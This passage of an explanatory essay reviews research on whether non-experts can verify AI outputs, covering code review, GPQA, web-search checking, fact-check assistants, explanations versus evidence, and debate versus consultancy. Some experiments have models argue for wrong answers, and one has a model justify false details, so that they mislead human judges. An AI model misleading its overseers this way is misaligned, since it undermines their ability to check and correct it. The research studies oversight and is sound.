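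This result is fairly consistent with the CriticGPT study, though it may seem to contradict it. Developers almost always kept correct comments about serious problems, as the results for the complete review show. But GPT-4's generic reviews missed more than half of those problems, and developers who received them searched less on their own. CriticGPT, by contrast, was trained specifically to find bugs and reviewed shorter pieces of code. The benefit of an automated review therefore seems to depend mostly on how many problems the tool finds, because reviewers don't reliably find the ones it misses.

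The sample was small, and the estimate is consistent with GPT-4's review doing anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding an inserted problem. The researchers didn't insert any false comments into the reviews, so the 89% doesn't measure how often developers accept an invented bug. They also chose programs that needed no specialist knowledge, so the study tests attention much more than expertise.

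Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their own comments before reading the tool's. That would keep their search for problems independent, but it would not save time.

### More recent evidence

Few controlled experiments have followed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relies on Tufano and colleagues for its warning about trusting AI reviews too much, and *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) lists experiments on people working with AI reviewers as future work. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared showing developers an AI review at the start with letting them ask for help as they worked. Developers generally preferred to start from the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how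 serious the change was. Given what Tufano and colleagues found, this arrangement may most discourage reviewers from looking elsewhere in the code.

Most newer studies test the tools without measuring what reviewers do with them. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best systems it tested caught about a third of known defects. One commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known defects, though 78.0% of its comments were useful. A reviewer who judged it by its comments would think it was good, and would miss most of the defects by checking only the code it flagged. Claude Opus 4.5 selected the test cases and wrote the reference comments, so some of those comments may be wrong.

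AI reviewers that catch nearly every flaw may also flag correct code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers almost always detected flaws planted in statistical analyses, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. A non-expert would have to work out which flags to ignore.

The tools can also lack the same knowledge that the reviewer lacks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions each. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. For bugs that only someone familiar with the field would recognize, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five attempts, the AI reviewer raised a different issue, about sorting, and declared the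 code correct. Five functions are too few to estimate how common this is, but a reviewer without that background would have had no way to tell that the AI was wrong. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers said that AI feedback can be incorrect because the AI lacks knowledge of the project that nobody has written down.

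Developers at work seem to accept AI feedback much less often than those in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes AI agents suggested, significantly less than for human suggestions. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of their AI reviewer's comments. Part of the difference is that keeping a comment in an experiment takes no work, while changing real code does and can break something. None of these percentages measures accuracy, since a developer can adopt a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

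### What running the code adds

A reviewer can check a critique's claim about what a program will do by running the program, without having to understand the code or decide whether the critic sounds convincing. For example, the faulty conversion function returns 377 instead of FF when converting 255 to hexadecimal. In the competition experiment, the researchers knew which solution was correct only because they had run the tests, which the contractors couldn't do.

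Running code helps the assistant too. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read the whole project than when it saw only the proposed change. Human reviewers also seem to rely more on running code when the code is AI-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities by time spent, and running or trying out the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones.

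Tests don't remove the need for expertise, because someone has to choose the inputs and know what the right output is. ChatGPT's file-opening function would pass any test that tried only an ordinary file inside /safedir and an ordinary file in an unrelated directory. A reviewer would have to think of trying /safedir_old or a symlink. A critique is most useful to a non-expert here, because it can suggest a test for the reviewer to run. The right output is easy to look up for the conversion function, but it may not be for a scientific calculation, and even specialists get it wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites an expert audit of SciCode, a set of programming problems with tests written by scientists. The audit found many tests and specifications that reject correct solutions.

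## Can non-experts check specialist answers by searching the web?

A reviewer can often check a claim about a program by running it, but a contract or an operation can't be tested that way. For most specialist answers, the closest substitute available to a non-expert is a web search. Whether a search is enough depends on the kind of knowledge the answer requires. Experts know many facts that anyone could look up, such as the usual dose of a drug or the wording of a rule. It is much harder to look up which of those facts matter in a particular case and how they apply, which experts also know.

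Roughly, the American rule against hearsay stops a witness from repeating what someone said outside court as proof that it was true. A web search quickly finds the rule and its exceptions, including one for remarks made in the excitement of a startling event. If a witness wants to repeat what a bystander said 20 minutes after a crash, a non-expert can find that exception but still has to decide whether the bystander was excited enough for it to apply. The non-expert also may not realize that a different exception fits better.

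### Science questions written to defeat a search

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), the best-known test of how much searching helps non-experts. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote the questions, then other experts and skilled non-experts with web access tried to answer them. If the other experts reach the intended answer, the question is probably clear and the answer is probably right. If non-experts still get the question wrong after a long search, the answer probably can't just be looked up.

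According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, the experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later. The non-experts got 34% right, despite spending over half an hour per question. Guessing evenly among the four options would give 25%. If we assume that people either know an answer or guess, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. This simplifies things, because people can often rule out an option or two, but it shows roughly how little searching helped.

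The experts chose and wrote GPQA's questions to have answers that are hard to find by searching, so we can't use GPQA to estimate what share of specialist questions are like this. It does show that many such questions exist, and that intelligence, time and a search engine don't make up for a lack of specialist training when answering them.

Model developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, describes these as the questions that the experts checking them answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the gap between the two groups, because it keeps the ones on which these particular experts did well and these particular non-experts did badly. (The 65% and 34% belong to the full set, although Artificial Analysis, which also compares models, attaches them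 to Diamond.)

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave Diamond questions to new non-experts recruited online, who still did poorly. On the 88 test questions, individuals got 38.3% right, and the majority answer was right 44.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 68.2%.

The largest models now score far higher. OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports a score of 96.0% on Diamond. The benchmark directory LabIndex lists a score of 81.3% on the same subset for the experts who checked the questions, though the way the questions were selected probably inflates that score. LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions, and Astra missed only about eight, so some of its misses may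 be due to faulty questions.

An assistant may therefore now outperform the experts who validated the question set, at least at answering exam questions of this kind. Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching design needs a model that is less capable than the experts, and Astra no longer is on these questions. A non-expert checking Astra's answers would be looking for perhaps four mistakes in a hundred, on questions that non-experts working alone usually get wrong.

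### Checking an answer with 20 minutes of research

GPQA's non-experts had to find the answers themselves. A rater usually has an answer to check, often with an argument that names the terms to look up, which could make the task easier. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 UK-based freelancers, after a preliminary experiment with chatbot conversations had produced no overall benefit.

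Each freelancer spent several weeks answering 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. An expert wrote the Lojban questions. The researchers, with help from domain experts, adapted the others from specialist materials so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Domain experts verified the answers.

For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and moved the slider again. The researchers had told them that these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 36 of the 48 (75%) were correct. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI systems such as ChatGPT, and moved the slider a final time.

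A random half of the participants also got research guidelines, which were six questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into, each marked as high, medium or low priority. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options were identical except that one used the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 gave high priority to looking up those two words, which was sensible. But it also made two suggestions that wouldn't help anyone choose: checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both options, and looking for a better translation than either.

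| Final accuracy | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 participants) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 participants) | 75% | 74% |

The participants each did about 16 hours of research and scored about 75%, the same score they would have gotten by accepting every answer without doing any research.

Participants' research led them to disagree with GPT-4 on some questions, but on balance their disagreements were no better than the model's answers. They scored 74%, about half a question below what GPT-4's answers would have earned, so they rejected roughly one right answer for every wrong answer they caught.

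The guidelines made no significant difference overall. The experiment would probably have detected a gain of about four questions out of 48, but it could have missed a smaller one. In the first wave, participants with guidelines did significantly worse than those without, but this difference disappeared in the second wave. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, explains that the pay and instructions changed between waves. Everyone earned $17.50 per question, and participants in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer. The second wave was also smaller, so the evidence that the guidelines did harm is weak. Neither wave showed any sign that they helped much.

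### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even on the 12 questions where the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so they must have noticed some signs of error, but not enough to make them less confident on average.

On average, the odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during their research, but this doesn't show that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone goes from 70% to 85% confident in GPT-4's answer on every question. They move towards the correct answer on the 36 questions GPT-4 got right and away from it on the 12 it got wrong, so their average confidence in the correct answer goes up. But they have learned nothing about which answers are wrong, and their accuracy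 is still 75%.

Recchia and colleagues asked participants to summarize briefly the reasoning behind each answer, and these summaries help explain what happened. Many participants had become more confident because they found nothing that contradicted the model. One, who wrongly accepted an answer about hearsay after finding several exceptions that seemed to fit, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another had used all the guidelines on a medical question and learned a good deal about the condition, but found nothing that specifically disputed GPT-4's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." A third admitted to not having come close to working out a legal question, and sided with the AI in the belief that it is usually right.

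The third participant's reasoning is fairly sensible for someone who has to choose an answer. The first two made a more interesting mistake. Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence for it only if you would probably have found something had the answer been wrong. In terms of odds,

odds after the search = odds before × P(find nothing, if the answer is right) / P(find nothing, if the answer is wrong)

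GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so about 150 of every 200 were right and 50 were wrong. If a specialist could spot the problem with 80% of the wrong answers, and nobody ever found a convincing objection to a right one, the specialist would reject 40 answers. Of the 160 left, 150 (94%) would be right. A non-expert who could spot only 10% of the wrong answers would reject 5, and 150 of the 195 left (77%) would be right. These detection rates are invented, but under them, finding no problem should make a specialist much more confident in an answer and a non-expert only slightly more confident. The participants seem to have treated their searches as if they were specialists' searches.

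A wrong answer can also contain a lot of true statements. An argument about hearsay may include a correct definition and a list of real exceptions, but rely on an exception that doesn't apply. Someone who checks it claim by claim will confirm most of it, and may never check the step that fails. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. The first wave's instructions may have encouraged this, because they told people who had run out of ideas to spend their remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. Participants in the second wave didn't get this instruction and had more money at stake, but they also became more confident in wrong answers.

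The guidelines were meant to direct people to the step that fails. To see whether they could have, Recchia and colleagues sent each question that GPT-4 had got wrong to a domain expert, along with GPT-4's answer and the six guidelines. On average, the experts thought only 39% of the guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Among the guidelines GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%.

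Each of these 12 questions had at least one useful guideline, but also several that didn't help. Splitting 20 minutes among six guidelines leaves little more than three minutes for each. Picking out the useful one takes the second kind of expertise, knowing which facts matter. A non-expert facing a question about surgery has no simple check like the one in the Lojban example, where anyone can see which suggestions are pointless by comparing the two sentences.

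The guidelines also didn't make people more suspicious of wrong answers. Participants with the guidelines moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as those without them, but slightly less towards its right ones.

### Would it help to search before seeing the answer?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. The participants' accounts support this, but misleading material on the web could also explain the rise. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of web text, so when it gets a question wrong, a search may turn up the same misleading material. People might then reach the wrong answer even if they had never seen the model's. To separate the two explanations, you would want to know how often people who search without seeing an AI answer choose the same wrong option.

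Recchia and colleagues had ten people answer the same questions using only web searches, and the group averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. By the same know-or-guess calculation as before, they knew 46% of the answers, compared with 12% for the non-experts on GPQA. Searching is evidently much more useful for some specialist questions than for others, though some of the ten may have already known some of the answers.

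The ten varied much more than the participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidelines. Seeing the answer first may pull people towards the model's accuracy, which would help the weakest participants and hold back the best. Ten people are far too few to establish this, and the experimenters did not assign them at random.

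If this is true, it would be better to have raters do their research before they see the model's answer. Their agreement with the model would then be evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that raters are right 73% of the time and the model 75%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those, and an expert could check the rest. In practice their mistakes would overlap, particularly if the web misleads both of them, so their accuracy when they agree would be lower than 89%. Tufano and colleagues made a similar recommendation for code review, but neither approach saves the rater time.

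### What a stronger model would change

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably write better guidelines. Participants in this experiment also got only a fixed list of questions, and couldn't ask the model to follow up on what they found or to select evidence for them. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested, and that people may show less confirmation bias when answers are easier to check, for instance because the judges are experts.

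Other features of the experiment make it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. Its findings on wrong answers come from 12 questions. Each question had only two options, so participants who rejected a wrong answer from GPT-4 automatically chose the right one, whereas a rater who rejects a wrong paragraph of legal advice may not know what should replace it. Some participants also had relevant expertise. Of the 116 people in the main experiment and the web-only group, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, including studies, though this made no significant difference to the results.

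A more accurate model would also leave raters less room to reject right answers by mistake. With GPT-4, a participant who caught all 12 wrong answers could reject up to 11 of the 36 right ones and still score higher than the model. If a model is right 96% of the time, as Astra is on GPQA Diamond, a rater who catches all four mistakes in a hundred answers gains nothing if they also reject four right ones. Raters would have to be correct nearly every time they overruled the model, and the participants in this experiment were correct about half the time.

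## Which helps raters more: evidence, explanations or the model's verdict?

The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then had to find the evidence themselves. An assistant can instead find the evidence and leave the conclusion to the rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared several arrangements at Google DeepMind by showing separate groups of raters different parts of the same assistant's output.

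### One fact-check, ten groups

Raters judged the accuracy of single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. An example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Raters could search the web. Three people trained in fact-checking had already rated each sentence, and their majority vote served as the reference answer.

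Jain and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and selected them for general competence, not fact-checking skill. Checking many of the sentences probably required careful searching more than specialist training, so the study is better evidence about raters who lack research skills than about raters who lack a background in law or medicine.

The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written. For example, it splits the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C into two smaller claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. It searches the web for each claim and selects the most relevant quotations, which a program checks word for word against the search results. One quotation gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg,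 and another gives the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. The assistant then compares the two numbers in its written reasoning and gives a verdict on each smaller claim and on the original one.

Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and used the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The main comparison concerns these sentences, which are the kind a developer has most reason to ask a person about.

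Each person belonged to one of ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the assistant's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. All the assisted groups read warnings that the help could be misleading.

### Results when the assistant was right and wrong

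Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy, and raters who saw them got 73.3% of the 280 sentences right. The paper gives two figures for the unassisted group, 69.3% in the main chart's caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. Only the lower figure fits the breakdown below, so the gain was probably six points rather than four. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), and raters shown the opposing fact-checks scored lowest (64.9%). Raters given the other forms of help scored slightly higher than the unassisted group, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

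| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is worked back from the other figures in its row.)

Evidence helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more in the first case, but made raters much less accurate in the second. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters gained about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the assistant was right and lost about 16 on the rest:

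0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 ≈ 2.4 points

If the accuracies in the first two columns stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would beat evidence alone whenever the assistant was right on more than about 74% of sentences. That may be why Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help did better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But a developer could simply use the assistant's verdicts on those sentences.

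It's less clear which part of the output causes the harm. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw verdicts with either the reasoning or the confidence score did significantly worse than the unassisted group. Raters who saw only the overall verdict, or the reasoning without a verdict, also did worse. Those differences weren't significant, but they were close enough that I wouldn't call a bare verdict safe.

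The claim that evidence does no harm also needs caution. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, but an assistant can quote the right sources and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, it might quote both vitamin C figures correctly but misjudge whether the amount is significant. A rater who sees only the quotations avoids that mistake. We therefore can't tell from their results what happens when the quotations are one-sided or come from a bad source, and a non-expert might do no better with those than with a bad argument.

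The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help. Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of seeing at least one difference as large as the one for evidence could be up to about one in five. In a follow-up with the same sentences, raters with evidence got 75.1% right, but some had taken part before, and there was no new unassisted group for comparison. Every form of help made raters slower, and those who saw only search results took longest.

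### What practice did

Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had done more fact-checking for this project and for other teams. Unassisted raters now got 82.7% of the full set right, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they got 74.1%, up from 67.3%.

For practised raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Those who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdicts and confidence score, got 70.0% of the difficult sentences right, significantly fewer than those with no help. One plausible explanation is that practised raters had become good enough at finding evidence themselves that the assistant's quotations added little. The verdicts still influenced them, but the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters now had more correct judgments that a wrong verdict could change.

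Unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences was about seven points higher among practised raters, roughly the gain that evidence had given less practised raters. Training therefore looks like a serious alternative to assistance, particularly as raters working alone can't be misled by an assistant's errors. But the researchers didn't randomly assign raters to practise. Weaker raters may have dropped out, which would raise the average even if nobody had improved. Some later raters may also have used the assistant in earlier rounds and learned from it, as Bulian and colleagues suggested their climate raters had learned from critiques.

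The raters improved through repeated work, and the study didn't test a training course. A fairer comparison would randomly assign new raters to either several hours of practice with feedback or an assistant, then test both groups with and without help. But practice at fact-checking might teach people how to search, which sources to trust and how to apply the rating rules without teaching them enough surgery to judge an answer about an operation. Even after practice, the raters were less accurate than the assistant on the full set.

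### Passages compared with explanations

A smaller experiment had already shown the contrast between evidence and explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool fact-checkers, and checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The participants were in five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims.

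One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search system. Instead of the paragraphs, a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had generated from them, with a verdict on whether the claim was true. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. A fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for and one against the claim.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
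|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 59% of claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 73% with paragraphs and 74% with an explanation. The explanations were right 78% of the time, so people who saw them would have done better by always agreeing. The main advantage of explanations was speed, as people took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs.

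People shown both the explanation and the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes and didn't do significantly better than people shown either alone. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the same paragraphs. With groups of 16, that difference is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results of Jain and colleagues, whose raters also had the evidence in view when they followed wrong verdicts. Showing the sources doesn't seem to be enough to keep a wrong explanation from misleading raters.

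The explanations for and against made people less likely to follow an answer, whether it was right or wrong. For example, one claim wrongly ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The explanation against it gave his correct rank, fifth, while the one in favour repeated that he was third. Some readers chose the wrong side because they couldn't tell from the text which rank was correct.

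When people in the explanation group correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they relied on a contradiction within it about 41% of the time. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Non-experts can spot such contradictions, but these should become rarer as models improve, making the remaining errors harder to catch this way.

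### Newer tests

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent replication. In the study, 162 people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what threatened an animal. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had an AI-written explanation.

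Overall accuracy was 86% with the full article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with explanations, with no significant difference. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the details, when only about 70% were correct. These figures imply that they caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with 74% for people with the article and 81% for people with the paragraphs. People with explanations also accepted nearly all the correct details, while people with the paragraphs wrongly rejected about one in six. The average time per correct judgment was 46 seconds with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with explanations.

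This study probably exaggerates the harm an honest assistant would do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each detail was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every detail, including the false ones. The model sometimes objected to a false detail anyway, but most people who saw one read an argument for it that they believed was an independent check.

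In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied explanations and sources separately in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. They used questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Everyone saw a model's verdict, which was wrong half the time. When the verdict was wrong, people answered correctly 22% of the time with the verdict alone, 17% with an added explanation, 32% with added links to sources, and 23% with both. When the verdict was right, explanations and links both tended to help.

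The links helped even though people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* also suggests that the way evidence is presented may matter, since a link leaves the rater to find the relevant passage, while the DeepMind assistant put a quotation on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed participants a claim and an AI's verdict, with two documents one click away on the same page. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

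With the documents so easy to reach, explanations didn't significantly increase over-reliance. People used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts without an explanation and 39% with one that justified the verdict. However, only 57% of people given such an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. The experiment also made over-reliance fairly easy to avoid, because people who doubted a verdict could choose "do more research" instead of committing to the opposite one. A rater who has to submit a label doesn't have that option.

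### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing in the explanation.

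Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's judgment of a review, or gave reasons for an answer to a logic question. Compared with simply showing the AI's confidence, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern on their difficult sentences.

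People may over-rely on AI because checking its answers takes too much effort. In the five studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which involved 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots. If so, people who accept an answer unchecked may be making a reasonable choice, because checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves.

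If that is right, explanations should help least where raters lack expertise. Anyone can compare 40 mg with 58.8 mg, so an explanation that depends on those numbers is easy to check. An explanation of why a hearsay exception applies may be short, but a non-expert has to learn a lot of law to check it.

Higher pay should then make checking more worthwhile. Jain and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that higher pay reduces over-reliance, but their own experiment didn't show this. They offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong rose from 61% to 67%, which was barely significant. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. So lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, unless many raters thought they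 couldn't earn the bonus.

### Asking for the rater's judgment first

Having raters answer before they see the assistant's advice is one form of what researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they did better with it. The benefit also went disproportionately to people who enjoy demanding thinking, and a developer can't assume that most raters do.

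Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people, given AI recommendations, judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. Judging first didn't protect the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment either, though they had done no research by then and may not have had much of a view.

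In the study by Irons and colleagues, judging a detail from the full article and then judging it again with the explanation would take up to 71 seconds, almost three times as long as using the explanation alone.

The other cost is correct advice that raters ignore because they have already made up their minds. Suppose there are two possible labels, the rater is right with probability a, the model is right with probability m, and the rater switches to the model's answer in a share s of their disagreements, whether or not the model is right. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so

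final accuracy = a + s × (m − a)

Suppose that judging first would cut s from 80% to 40%. On the 280 difficult sentences, where unassisted raters scored 67.3% and the assistant 60.5%, accuracy would rise by about 2.7 points, but raters would also reject about 17% of the assistant's correct verdicts, up from about 6%. On the full set, where unassisted raters scored 75.1% and the assistant 87.7%, accuracy would fall by about five points.

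The formula doesn't account for the main reason to have raters judge first, which is the hope that thinking about a question will make them better at telling good advice from bad. If it doesn't, judging first helps only where raters are more accurate than the model, as they were on the sentences where the DeepMind assistant's confidence was lowest.

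## Does hearing two models argue help a judge who lacks the knowledge?

Si et al. and Jain et al. showed people opposing arguments, but neither side could reply to the other. In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers and respond to each other over several rounds before the judge decides.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Rewarding a model for convincing the judge gives it a reason to expose its opponent's false claims and to avoid making false claims itself. In the hearsay example, one debater might rely on the exception for excited remarks, and the other might reply that the bystander had spent the 20 minutes since the crash calmly directing traffic. A judge who had never heard of the exception would then know that the answer depends on whether the bystander was still excited when speaking. This reasoning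 assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model. The experimenters assign the model an answer to argue for, and half the time that answer is wrong. In open consultancy, the model chooses the answer itself, which is much closer to what a chatbot normally does. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues were judging a simple form of open consultancy.

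### Stories the judges hadn't read

The best-known experiments use QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. In an early experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the full text did no better with these arguments than without them (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). In a follow-up, the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

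Michael and colleagues let judges continue the exchange for as long as they wanted, but deducted a little from their score for each extra round. The stories were science fiction, so judges had almost no basis for guessing. Debaters could read the whole story and quote short passages, which the website marked as genuine. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and most came from New York University's debate team. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so that judges saw similar amounts of material in both set-ups.

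In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of questions but only AI debaters. To make GPT-4 Turbo more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most convincing. In the final test, 21 judges each answered 47 questions.

| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
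|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, made more persuasive (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues got 60% right with no help. People with the text and unlimited time get about 89% right on QuALITY's hard questions, and probably more on the clearer ones used in the study. So judges who had seen only a 900-word debate transcript were almost as accurate as people who could read the whole story.

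The result in the middle row of the table is probably due to GPT-4 being bad at misleading judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. In about half of the mistakes with human consultants, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

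Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is the most hopeful result for debate, because it suggests that the method could improve as models do. But they showed it only with models as judges. Those judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when debaters could quote and argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. As in the fact-checking experiments, much of the judges' accuracy seems to have come from the evidence.

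### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in these experiments were non-experts only because they hadn't read the story. If the question is why a captain turned his ship around, one debater can quote the line in which he receives the order. Any reader can understand that line, so quoting it gives the judge the knowledge they lacked.

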